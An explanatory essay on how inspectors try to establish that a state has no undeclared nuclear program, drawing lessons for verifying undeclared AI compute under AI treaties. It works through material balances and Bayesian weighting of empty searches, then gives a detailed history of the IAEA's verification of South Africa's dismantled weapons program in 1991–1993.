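# Proving that a state has no hidden program: South Africa, Iraq, Iran and undeclared AI compute

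## Why it is hard to show that nothing is hidden

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and gives it an initial report, which is supposed to list all the nuclear material in the country. IAEA inspectors then check the list against what they find. By counting and weighing the material, they can show that the list is accurate, but not that the state left nothing off it.

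South Africa built nuclear weapons, dismantled them in secret, and then had to persuade inspectors that none remained. Iraq destroyed banned weapons without outside witnesses, and later could not convince the governments that invaded it in 2003 that they were gone. Iran built enrichment plants without declaring them, and since their exposure its adversaries have given its assurances little weight. Proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty, because a state might have to show that it has no undeclared AI compute, meaning AI chips or work done on them that it should have reported but did not.

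### One discovery and many empty searches

Finding one running enrichment plant that a state never declared proves that it has a hidden program, but finding only tractors in a warehouse tells an inspector nothing about the rest of the country. In an interview that the IAEA Bulletin (2004) reported, Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA from 1981 to 1997 and the United Nations (UN) inspections in Iraq from 2000 to 2003, compared the task to proving that there is no tennis ball in a room, or no anthrax in all of Iraq. A patient searcher could empty the room, but nobody can search a whole country that way, and a state can move what it is hiding between visits.

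What inspectors find can also be ambiguous. Blix's teams made about 700 inspections in Iraq, and in three cases they found something at a site that intelligence agencies had suggested: a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters, and several empty chemical warheads. These could have been part of an active program or left over from one that had ended, and Blix told the UN Security Council that he needed more inspections to know which.

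The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, and it aims for "credible assurances" instead. Blix thought the main difficulty was with small things, and he doubted that any inspection system could guarantee the absence of limited research work or equipment (Carnegie Endowment, 2004).

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a merchant gives an auditor a list of 100 crates. The auditor finds and opens all 100, and each holds what the list shows, so the list is correct. But it is incomplete, because a 101st crate sits in a cousin's garage. Further work on the 100 crates will not reveal it. The auditor needs evidence from outside the list, such as a supplier's invoice for 101 crates or a neighbor who saw a van at the garage.

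A state's declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the state should have declared. For about two decades, IAEA inspectors worked almost entirely on correctness. Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's reform program of the 1990s, explained in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors verified a state's initial report and then continued location by location, tacitly assuming the report was complete. This practice ended because of two events in 1991, the discovery of Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons program and an instruction from the IAEA's governing board to verify the completeness of South Africa's report.

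Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older nuclear verification system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although every weapons program it missed came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. Baker also reports that the IAEA plans for a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive material at declared facilities, but that figure does not apply to facilities the inspectors do not know about.

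A safeguards conclusion can be true and still leave out a state's nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on specified items, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's finding that those items "remained in peaceful activities". India and Pakistan have both tested nuclear weapons, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because the weapons were never among the safeguarded items.

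### Uranium, enrichment and the material balance

Nuclear accounts can be checked more thoroughly than a list of crates, because the quantities in them are linked by physical laws. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and 99.3% uranium-238. An enrichment plant splits uranium into two streams, one richer in U-235 and one poorer. Product below 20% U-235 is low enriched uranium (LEU), the usual reactor fuel. At 20% or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons normally use about 90%. The poorer stream is depleted uranium, also called tails.

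The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out, either 25 kg of U-235 in HEU or 8 kg of plutonium. The agency estimates that a state could turn HEU metal into finished weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months starting from LEU.

Measuring an enrichment plant's tails can reveal hidden production. A plant that makes 25 kg of U-235 in the form of 90% HEU, and leaves 0.3% U-235 in its tails, needs about 6.2 tonnes of natural uranium containing 43.6 kg of U-235. Of that, 25 kg leaves in under 28 kg of product and the other 18.6 kg stays in about 6.2 tonnes of tails. If the operator declares only 20 kg, its records must account for the other 5 kg. If it records them as part of the tails, the tails should contain 0.38% U-235 instead of 0.30%, a difference that a laboratory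 can detect. IAEA inspectors later reconstructed South Africa's production from a similar kind of uranium balance.

The formal version is the material balance, which inspectors draw up for a defined area over a defined period:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock physically measured at the end. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the recorded stock, PB + X − Y, minus PE. If a plant starts with 1,000 kg, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg, its recorded stock is 1,050 kg. If staff then measure 1,046 kg, MUF is 4 kg.

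When nuclear material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. When it flows as gas, powder or liquid, some gap is normal because every scale and every sample has an error. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% when an enrichment plant closes its balance, 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% for a separate waste store. At a reprocessing plant handling 800 kg of plutonium in a period, the standard error is therefore 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. The IAEA lists "diversion into MUF" among the known methods of concealment, in which the operator removes a little material at a time and passes off the loss as measurement error. An operator can also falsify receipts and discards, borrow material from another plant while the inspectors visit, or replace real fuel with dummies.

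A balance that closes is therefore good evidence about known material. It is evidence of completeness only to the extent that it covers everything a secret program could have drawn on, including imports, mines, closed plants and old waste. A hidden plant that runs on unrecorded uranium does not affect any declared balance.

### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds nothing is still evidence that a state has no hidden program, and Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising an estimate as evidence comes in, can be used to calculate how much the estimate should change. Suppose an observer gives each of 1,000 states a 20% chance of having a hidden program. On that estimate, 200 have one and 800 do not. If inspectors visit them all and find 70% of the programs that exist, they catch 140 and miss 60. They also find nothing in the 800 states without programs, so 60 of the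 860 states where they find nothing have a hidden program. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the chance from 20% to about 7%.

In general, if p is the starting estimate and d the probability that a search would find a real program,

chance after an empty search = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

A second, independent search of the same quality catches 42 of the remaining 60, leaving 18 among 818 states, or about 2%. Each further round lowers this estimate but never to zero.

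The chance that a state has a hidden program after an empty search depends heavily on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 states have hidden programs. If inspectors would find a program only 10% of the time, they catch 20 of the 200, and a state where they find nothing still has about an 18% chance of hiding one. Ten independent searches, each with the same 10% detection rate, reduce that chance to 8%, which is slightly worse than the result of a single search with a 70% detection rate. The number of inspections a state has undergone is therefore a poor guide unless we also know how likely each one was to find a program.

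The starting estimate matters nearly as much, and nobody measures it. An observer who starts at 60% and sees the same two good searches find nothing ends at 12%, while one who starts at 20% ends at 2%, and neither has made a mistake. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) uses a far more detailed model of an arms inspection to assess whether the host is cheating, with probability tables that run to thousands of entries. Some of its inputs are also somewhat arbitrary, and the paper looks for ways to build confidence in them.

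### When the suspect leads the tour

The observer's estimate falls from 7% to 2% only if the second search is independent of the first. If the 60 programs that the first inspection missed are in buildings the host never opens, a second tour with the same host will miss them too, and the estimate should stay at 7%. If the host picked every stop from the start, d was always close to zero and the estimate should have stayed at 20%.

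*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification (2018)*, a proposal for a freeze of North Korea's nuclear program, uses separate tests for whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. North Korea would hand over a sealed declaration of its sites, then open one entry at a time and invite American inspectors to that site. These visits would test correctness. To test completeness, the United States would name the coordinates of a suspected site, and North Korea would have to show whether the sealed list contained it. According to the proposal, North Korea would do best to submit a full list at the outset, because the United States could name any site at any time.

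Choosing the sites does not make the inspectors fully independent either. Blix complained that the main Western intelligence came from Iraqi defectors who wanted regime change, and one bad informant can send inspectors to a dozen wrong addresses. Finding nothing at all twelve discredits the informant but does much less to clear the rest of the country. Blix's 700 inspections were therefore not independent tests. If they had been, and each had a 1% chance of finding a real program, finding none would have cut a 20% suspicion to about 0.02%, which is far less doubt than most governments felt in March 2003.

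### Four kinds of evidence

Inspectors combine several kinds of evidence, which fail in different ways. They start by checking that a country's nuclear material accounts balance, but balanced accounts can miss material that was never recorded. To narrow that gap, IAEA analysts also check whether the country's uranium production, imports and purchases of special equipment fit its declared nuclear program.

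Searches include visits, dust and soil samples, and satellite images. They give the strongest proof when they succeed, but they depend on somebody knowing where to look. For undeclared sites, the IAEA relies a good deal on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share.

Inspectors can often learn about a past program only from records and witnesses, since no search can find a weapon that was melted down years ago. Operating logs record a plant's daily work, and the people who ran it can explain the gaps. Blix put great weight on such evidence in Iraq, where in February 2003 the government gave him the names of hundreds of people who, it said, had taken part in destroying the banned weapons. But the suspect state keeps the archive and employs the witnesses. Hooper noted that inspectors may need access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide, and he compared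 South Africa with North Korea. South Africa cooperated through a long and difficult process that ended in success. North Korea cooperated well at first, then less and less as problems surfaced, and in 2003 the IAEA still could draw no conclusion about whether the country's initial report was complete.

Seals, cameras and repeated visits give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment have been, but only from the day monitoring begins. If the record breaks, inspectors have to reconstruct the missing period from accounts and testimony, with the weaknesses of both.

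### Wanting to be believed, and refusing to believe

An honest state has a strong reason to put up with all this, because a rival that is not convinced may attack it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that could shift the balance of power by investing in arms, and a rival that could attack first. When the rival can see the investment decision perfectly, peace holds, because the threat of attack deters the investment. When it cannot, the state may be tempted to arm before the rival can respond. The rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence, even if the state has no program.

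What stops such a state from simply opening every door? Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, answer that inspectors see more than they came for. The visit that shows a base holds no banned weapons also shows how to attack the base. In their model a rival detects secret arming with some probability τ, and an agreement without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

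The left side is what a cheat stands to lose. S is the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the arming succeeds (probability λ) or because it fails and the rival notices anyway. The factor δ discounts the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of success times the difference between W, the value of being armed, and V, what the cheat would get after punishment, minus the cost of arming, k. Admitting inspectors raises τ, which helps deter cheating, but it can also worsen the inspected state's prospects if war comes regardless. If it worsens them enough, no level of openness works for both sides. Coe and Vaynman read Iraq this way. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein,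 and the obstruction kept the world unconvinced.

Some states also prefer to leave some other countries unsure whether they have a hidden program. Blix suspected that Iraq did not mind its neighbors' doubts, and compared its conduct to putting up a "Beware of the dog" sign without having a dog.

An observer can weigh the evidence correctly and still not be reassured. If a preventive strike would work, and a government thinks a surprise bomb would be 100 times as bad for it as the strike, it does better by striking whenever it puts the chance of a hidden program above 1%. Two good searches that find nothing still leave a 2% chance, so they do not reassure it. They would reassure a government that puts the ratio at ten, because its threshold is 10%. The formal burden of proof also falls on the suspected state. Baker's report notes that the IAEA can report a state without proving diversion,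 because being unable to verify compliance is enough.

How much doubt to tolerate is ultimately a political choice, which people can make in bad faith as well as out of caution. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a measurement. Opponents of a ban could point to a real method of evasion, setting off the bomb in a large cavity to muffle the shock, and make the assumptions most favorable to a cheat. Each such argument raised the standard of proof, which required more inspections and made the Soviet fear of spying worse. The treaty that the governments signed later that year did not ban underground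 tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

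## South Africa before the disclosure: the inspections of 1991 and 1992

By the end of 1989 South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. All were gun-type devices, which use a propellant to fire one piece of HEU down a barrel into another, so that together they are enough for a nuclear explosion. This design is simple enough for engineers to trust without a nuclear test. In a 1994 history of the program for the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), David Albright estimated that each bomb held about 55 kg of HEU and that most would have exploded with the force of 10,000 to 18,000 tons of TNT. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, examined the designs for the IAEA in 1993. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), he counts only five of the six bombs as weapons, because the first was suitable only for a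 test in an underground shaft.

Officials later said they had never planned to use the bombs in battle. The government would neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government would tell Western powers about the bombs in private, and if that brought no help, it would announce them publicly or set one off underground. Until then, the plan depended on secrecy. Armscor, the state arms company, built the later bombs at Circle, a site hidden inside a vehicle test ground, where the sign at the turning read "Workshop".

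### Taking the bombs apart in secret

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the threat that had justified the bombs was fading. He asked for a study of how to dismantle them and approved the dismantling in principle that November. His government also decided to keep both the program and its dismantling secret until South Africa had joined the NPT. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee in charge of the work, gives 26 February 1990 as the official end of the program because de Klerk confirmed his instructions in writing that day. The pilot enrichment plant that made the HEU had shut down on 1 February.

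Workers began dismantling the first bomb in July 1990. They melted the HEU, and trucks carried it at night to the AEC's research center at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. According to ISIS, Armscor at first posted military guards along the road, but stopped after a resident demanded to know what was going on. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. The last HEU reached the AEC on the night of 5 to 6 September, and on 16 September the government signed its safeguards agreement, which took effect at once.

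The agreement required South Africa to list the nuclear material it held on 30 September 1991. By then the uranium from the bombs was plain metal in an AEC store, and South Africa included it in the initial report it sent to the IAEA on 30 October 1991. That report did not mention the weapons, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, points out in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

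Meanwhile, Armscor was cleaning up Circle. Its workers removed walls in the room where they had processed uranium, broke up the concrete floor and reduced the radioactivity to the natural background level. An Armscor official told Albright that they wanted plausible deniability, and that several of them thought no one would ever reveal the program.

### What the inspectors asked for

By 1991, people had claimed for years that South Africa had a weapons program. In September, the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked Hans Blix to verify "the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations and material". The UN General Assembly made a similar request in November. The General Conference's wording mattered later because it covered plants and uranium but did not mention what the state had done with them.

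Blix's agency appointed a team of senior safeguards staff, which met South African officials five times between December 1991 and August 1992. The AEC first offered the operating records of the pilot enrichment plant. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team welcomed the offer but thought it insufficient, and the AEC agreed to hand over more:

- the pilot plant's accounts as well as its operating records, with its electricity consumption since 1980
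- the same records for a larger plant, the Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant, which made LEU for power reactors
- the history of all nuclear material flows, including imports
- the AEC's own yearly figures for material unaccounted for

The team could check the plant's records against electricity data. South Africa's process, which spun uranium gas through small fixed tubes, used a lot of power, so running the plant for longer than recorded would have shown up in the data. But the data started in 1980, so it did not cover the plant's first HEU, made between January 1978 and August 1979, before a breakdown stopped production for almost two years.

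A state under such an agreement has to keep its records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The team checked them at random for consistency and studied in detail the periods when production had risen or fallen. Since the records came from the state under suspicion, the team also had to ask whether they were genuine. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a conversation recorded by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, former inspectors recall that South Africa let them take samples of the records and that agencies in several countries dated the paper and ink. All of the agencies got the right dates. One inspector added that he never doubted the records, because he thought nobody could fake the habits of the people who kept them.

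The AEC withheld only the shipping documents for uranium it had bought outside safeguards, because it wanted to protect the suppliers. Imported natural uranium had gone into the pilot plant until 1979, and for this part of the uranium balance the team had only the AEC's own records.

Inspectors also made routine checks that the declared material was there. By September 1993 the IAEA had made more than 150 inspections of individual sites in South Africa, on missions scheduled monthly. In August 1992 its inspectors counted the stocks at different plants at nearly the same time, which guards against material being moved between plants and counted twice.

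The team visited every place it asked to see. Officials showed it the enrichment plants, the laboratories and leftover equipment from an abandoned centrifuge project, a waste store and a plant that processed uranium from gold mines. The IAEA had identified some places itself, including the desert range at Vastrap.

### "No evidence", and two balances that did not close

In September 1992 the team reported that it had found "no evidence" that South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. It judged the declared amounts of enriched and depleted uranium to be consistent with the historical records, allowing for the difficulty of evaluating fifteen years of old data and for the quality of South Africa's accounting.

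The team had also calculated a U-235 balance for each enrichment plant and found an "apparent discrepancy" at both, but it gave no figures. It thought poor accounting might be the cause, because the pilot plant's staff had measured the enriched product carefully but had no formal program for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium. The AEC explained that managers saw little financial value in the depleted uranium.

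Inaccurate measurements of depleted uranium can hide enough U-235 for a bomb. Stumpf writes that the pilot plant's depleted uranium filled more than 270 cylinders, that these held far more U-235 than all the HEU, and that nobody had analyzed them accurately enough for safeguards. If, for example, the cylinders held 1,000 kg of U-235 and the measurements could be off by 5%, the uncertainty would be 50 kg, about as much U-235 as one South African bomb contained.

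The team received the AEC's yearly figures for material unaccounted for but left them out of its calculations. The AEC's staff had lacked instruments to measure the uranium still inside the equipment, and plant managers had not wanted to stop production to drain it.

The registers of material going in and out, the power data and the records of which parts of the plant were running did agree with each other and with the declared output of enriched uranium. I think this makes a large hidden stock unlikely, but a gap of unknown size is as consistent with missing HEU as with careless weighing. The agency could not match the pilot plant's HEU output to the declaration until September 1993, after the weapons program had become public.

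### What the team saw at Vastrap and Building 5000

In August 1977, Soviet intelligence detected preparations for a nuclear test at Vastrap and alerted the United States, so the inspectors who went there in 1992 had good reason to expect to find something. They found a corrugated metal building about twenty meters wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor at one side. Their hosts told them that the South African Air Force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The team took environmental samples and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there.

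That finding was accurate, because South Africa had called off the 1977 test. But the inspectors' samples, which could have revealed an explosion, could not reveal the two test shafts South Africa had drilled at Vastrap, 385 and 216 meters deep. ISIS reports that Armscor put up the shed in the 1980s so that its engineers could check whether a shaft was still usable, while the military held target practice nearby as cover. The engineers pumped water out of the shaft and hauled it off the site in containers, in case a wet patch of desert revealed the work. Kelley recalls that the hosts presented the shed as a garage and had placed a stand for draining engine oil over the shaft. He dates this to 1993, but the IAEA's report shows that inspectors had heard much the same story a year earlier.

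Building 5000 stood in a valley away from the main complex at Pelindaba. According to ISIS, the IAEA learned of it from Western intelligence. Officials told the team that it had been a general-purpose critical facility, where physicists bring uranium just to the point of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They said the AEC's reactor group had abandoned it in the early 1980s. The team found it empty except for some radioactive waste and old equipment.

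Most of this was true, but officials left out what the building was for. In the late 1970s scientists had briefly made HEU metal go critical there to confirm that the bomb would work. Kelley describes a 35 kg stack of HEU plates surrounded by steel, which the scientists used to check the computer codes behind the bomb's design. In a nearby building, an operator pushed the two halves of an actual device toward each other by hand with a measuring stick, stopping just short of a chain reaction. Even traces of HEU in Building 5000 would not have disproved the officials' account, since a civilian critical facility could have left them too.

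The inspectors had picked two of the right places and still had little chance of finding a weapons program at either.

### Did South Africa owe them the truth?

Stumpf argues that South Africa had no obligation to reveal the program. He writes that the NPT applies from the day a state joins, and that the General Conference had asked only about nuclear material and facilities, a request that did not cover projects that had ended before accession. Albright agrees that the treaty did not oblige South Africa to reveal past weapons work, and Kelley adds that the country did not have to say where its HEU had come from.

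Stumpf told Albright that the government delayed acknowledging the program because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq and because South Africa's political strife made the admission difficult. The fear of confrontation was reasonable. Kelley remembers that most of the inspectors who came in 1993 had worked in Iraq and arrived expecting lies and interference. But he also says the two sides were cooperating within a day or two, so an earlier admission might have gone better than the government expected.

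Critics can accept Stumpf's reading of the treaty and still hold that South Africa deceived the inspectors. On that reading, South Africa could have declined to account for its past, but officials at Vastrap gave the team a misleading answer while the country was promising full transparency and access "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". The cleaning of Circle also suggests that some of the people involved hoped to keep the secret permanently. Dismantlement also continued after South Africa joined the treaty. The last HEU from the bombs came back eight weeks later, and Armscor was still destroying components and design documents in 1992, while inspectors were in the country.

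I find the critics more persuasive on conduct and Stumpf more persuasive on the law.

South Africa's uranium inventory could be complete even though the country had hidden its weapons program, because it had declared the HEU from its bombs. But without the program's history, the inventory was harder to check. Inspectors could learn from the plant's records how much HEU it had made, but only the weapons records could show how much had gone into each bomb and come back out.

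ISIS reports that the inspectors suspected a weapons program soon after they arrived, because of the large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal at Pelindaba. Demetrius Perricos, who led the later work on the weapons, says in the PNNL conversation that nobody makes so much HEU just to fuel a research reactor, and that the agency would have had to say so if South Africa had not. He was speaking years later, and the 1992 report mentions no such suspicion, though safeguards information is confidential and South Africa had insisted on strict secrecy.

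Newspapers revealed the secret stock of weapon-grade uranium, then estimated its size. In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), which won the country's first fully democratic election in 1994, charged that the government might have hidden some of it from the IAEA. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament about the bombs and acknowledged that such accusations were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign". The ANC welcomed the disclosure but kept asking what else the government had left out.

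## How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's uranium production in 1993

When de Klerk told Parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, two IAEA inspectors were at Pelindaba to find out why the pilot enrichment plant's U-235 accounts did not balance. De Klerk offered the IAEA full access to the program's sites and records, and the next day the inspectors visited some of the main weapons facilities.

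Until then the agency had been checking whether South Africa had declared all its uranium. Now it also had to find out what had happened to the bombs. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) lists the team's wider objectives. The team was to confirm that all the nuclear material from the weapons had returned to peaceful use under safeguards, that Armscor had destroyed the weapon parts, and that the workshops had closed or changed to other work. It was also to check South Africa's account of when and how it had built the bombs, watch workers close the test shafts, and plan how to detect any revival of the program.

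IAEA inspectors were used to counting uranium, and Perricos recalls in the PNNL conversation that his team had never seen a nuclear weapon. The agency's staff are not supposed to learn bomb design through their jobs, so it needed someone who already understood it. Kelley, the only IAEA employee with a weapons clearance from a nuclear-armed state, examined the designs, while about a dozen others worked on the uranium. The team visited three times, in late April, June and August. Kelley (2023) estimates in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field and the uranium work took hundreds.

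### Why the depleted uranium mattered so much

The inspectors could accurately weigh and analyze the HEU in the AEC's store, but this showed only how much South Africa had kept. To estimate how much it had made, they had to take the U-235 in the natural uranium fed into the pilot plant and subtract the U-235 in the plant's depleted uranium, which had been badly measured. Most of the remaining U-235 should have been in HEU.

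The figures below are an illustration, not South Africa's data. Suppose a plant takes in 200.6 tonnes of natural uranium containing 1,426 kg of U-235, and its operator declares HEU containing 506 kg of that U-235. The other 920 kg should then be in 200 tonnes of depleted uranium, which would be 0.46% U-235. A slightly different laboratory result changes the answer as follows.

| Measured U-235 content of the depleted uranium | U-235 in the 200 tonnes | U-235 that should be in HEU | Compared with the declared 506 kg |
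|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4475% | 895 kg | 531 kg | 25 kg appears to be missing |
| 0.4600% | 920 kg | 506 kg | the balance closes |
| 0.4725% | 945 kg | 481 kg | 25 kg more than expected |

An error of 0.0125 percentage points in 200 tonnes is 200,000 kg × 0.000125, or 25 kg of U-235, which is one significant quantity. A reading less than 3% too low would therefore make an honest operator look as if it had hidden enough for a bomb. A reading too high by the same amount could conceal a real theft, because 25 kg of U-235 that had left the plant as HEU would appear to be in the depleted uranium.

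The pilot plant's uncertainty was about ten times larger. Cochran's *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994) combined figures that the AEC released in July 1993 with a tonnage from another source. By his account, the plant left about 371 tonnes of depleted uranium with an average U-235 content of 0.456%. The standard error of that average was 0.071 percentage points, or about 263 kg of U-235. The AEC gave the uncertainty in the HEU as 526 kg, using two standard errors. Cochran estimated that South Africa's HEU contained only about 660 kg of U-235 in all.

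The measurements were poor partly because the AEC had filled the cylinders in layers, typically five or six to a cylinder, and the U-235 content of the depleted uranium had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life. Stumpf adds that nobody had mixed the contents, so a sample from one layer could differ a good deal from the rest of the cylinder.

South Africa did not publish the size of its HEU stock or of the gap in the balance. The AEC said only that the 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times the "actual discrepancy". Cochran concluded that the gap was below 105 kg, and probably above 88 kg because otherwise the AEC could have said "six times". He also assumed that South Africa had less HEU than the balance implied, since a surplus would have caused little concern. A gap of that size would be enough for about two bombs of the South African type. The AEC said the missing U-235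 was still in the depleted uranium. Cochran replied that a more accurate measurement could just as easily widen the gap as close it.

A gap of 100 kg is unremarkable when the standard error is 263 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest operator would see a gap at least that large about seven times in ten. An operator who had hidden 100 kg would be about as likely to see the same result, so the balance could hardly distinguish between the two operators. An observer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that South Africa had hidden 100 kg would raise that estimate to about 21%. The inspectors needed a better balance or a different kind of evidence, and they looked for both.

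### Rebuilding fifteen years of operation

Members of the team returned four times between September 1992 and September 1993 to work on the discrepancies. They went through the pilot plant's history with AEC officials, one period of operation or shutdown at a time. Three IAEA safeguards officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, write in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995) that the most useful records concerned HEU that workers had recovered after the plant closed. The AEC had not measured this uranium while the plant was running, and the gap became much smaller once the inspectors took account of it.

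The inspectors also estimated the most HEU the plant could have made. If that figure had been well above the declared amount, South Africa could have produced some in secret. The plant's daily records included the number of separating modules available, the rate at which uranium flowed in, and the laboratory's results for the feed, the product and the depleted stream. An inspector named Rich recalls in the PNNL conversation that the team recreated fifteen years of operation with hand calculators.

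The calculation also had to account for uranium lost in the plant. The plant ran on a mixture of uranium gas and hydrogen, and some of the uranium was lost in chemical reactions. In August 1979 a runaway reaction of this kind shut the plant down. An estimate that ignored these losses would have been too high, making it seem that South Africa was hiding HEU it had never made. The AEC supplied technical reports from the plant's lifetime that described the losses, along with copies of several thousand operating records and some original specimens.

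This estimate had the advantage of not depending on what was in the old cylinders, but it still depended on the AEC's records and its account of how the process behaved. South Africa had developed the process itself, and before 1991 the IAEA had known almost nothing about how the plant worked. An operator that wanted to hide HEU could have exaggerated the losses. But the technical reports dated from the years when the plant was running, and laboratories had confirmed the age of sample records. South Africa was outside the NPT at the time and nobody expected inspectors, so the people who kept the logs had little reason to falsify them. The inspectors could also compare thousands of daily entries with one another, and a false set would have had to be consistent throughout.

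VERTIC (2021), a British treaty-verification organization, describes the South African case as the only practical attempt to verify how much fissile material an enrichment program had produced outside international safeguards. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

### Tracing the HEU to Armscor and back

The AEC made the HEU and Armscor made it into bomb parts, so each had its own records of the transfers between them. The inspectors audited these transfers. Armscor's records of dismantling the HEU parts were detailed enough to match against the AEC's nuclear accounts. The IAEA concluded that all the HEU the AEC had supplied for weapons had been returned, and that it was under safeguards when South Africa's agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. The inspectors also audited the HEU that Armscor had processed into fuel for SAFARI-1, a research reactor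 at Pelindaba, and reached the same conclusion.

According to Cochran, the uranium in the first weapon was impure and only about 80% U-235, so the AEC later removed it and ran it through the enrichment plant again. Anyone who added up the plant's output without allowing for this would have counted the same U-235 twice and found a shortage that did not exist.

An audit of this kind can show that Armscor returned everything it received, but it cannot detect HEU that was missing from both sets of books. The inspectors could check for such HEU only by reconstructing the plant's output. If the reconstruction was right, there was no unrecorded HEU.

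The audit could not cover the natural and depleted uranium that engineers had used in experimental devices. The AEC and Armscor told the team that they had kept no records of transfers of this uranium to Armscor because they regarded it as having little nuclear significance or financial value. The inspectors measured what Armscor had returned after the program ended, and the amount matched summary records, but they could not compare it with what Armscor had received. This gap was much less serious than missing HEU would have been, because neither material can be used as the core of a gun-type bomb. A state would need about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and an enrichment plant to make one significant quantity of HEU.

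### Logbooks, bomb parts and test shafts

By the time the team arrived in April 1993, Armscor had destroyed most of the sensitive components and nearly all of the technical documents. It had kept some bomb parts, several of them cut up or damaged, and the "build-history" logbooks recording what went into each weapon. It also had brief handwritten lists of the components removed during dismantling. The inspectors compared the logbooks with the lists, then checked the identification numbers on the surviving parts against both, and found that they all agreed.

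South Africa did not want a group of foreign weapons experts to study its designs. Perricos recalls that it allowed him, as head of the team, to see the records with one person from a nuclear-armed state. Much of the paperwork was in Afrikaans, which he could not read. A Norwegian colleague who had lived in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium helped translate, and the group spent about four days in a vault checking the papers against one another.

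The check was weaker where Armscor had kept less evidence. It had no records of dismantling the non-nuclear parts of the first device, or of destroying the parts of the experimental devices that came before the production models. Inspectors could compare South African documents about the components Armscor had melted down or blown up, but could no longer examine the components themselves.

The inspectors also looked for sites that South Africa had left out. They visited every facility on the government's list and others that they had identified themselves. These included an abandoned coal mine at Witbank, where South Africa had briefly stored the first device, and a military ammunition depot at Roedtan, where it had built a high-security vault to store weapons. The inspectors found no apparent link between the bomb program and Alkantpan, a firing range where engineers had tested armor-piercing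 ammunition made of depleted uranium. The IAEA used information from its member states to check that it had seen all the relevant places.

The two test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, were easier to deal with because inspectors could watch them being filled instead of relying on South African records of what had happened. The IAEA and South Africa agreed that a shaft would count as useless once restoring it would be harder or more expensive than drilling a new one. Armscor drew up a plan that included the team's suggestions and started work in June 1993. After some practical difficulties, workers finished filling the shafts with sand and reinforced concrete plugs at several depths between 26 and 30 July, while IAEA inspectors watched. Members of the team returned on 11 August and confirmed that the shafts were unusable.

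### What the IAEA concluded in September 1993

The IAEA submitted its findings to the General Conference in September 1993. It reported that, "having regard to the normal uncertainties expected to be involved" in old plant records, it was "reasonable to conclude" that the U-235 in the pilot plant's products was "consistent with the uranium feed". It also found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

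"Consistent" here means that the remaining gap was small enough for ordinary errors to explain. The IAEA reported that the team had substantially reduced the gap, but it published neither its original nor its remaining size, so outsiders could not tell whether the remaining uncertainty was smaller or larger than one bomb's worth of HEU.

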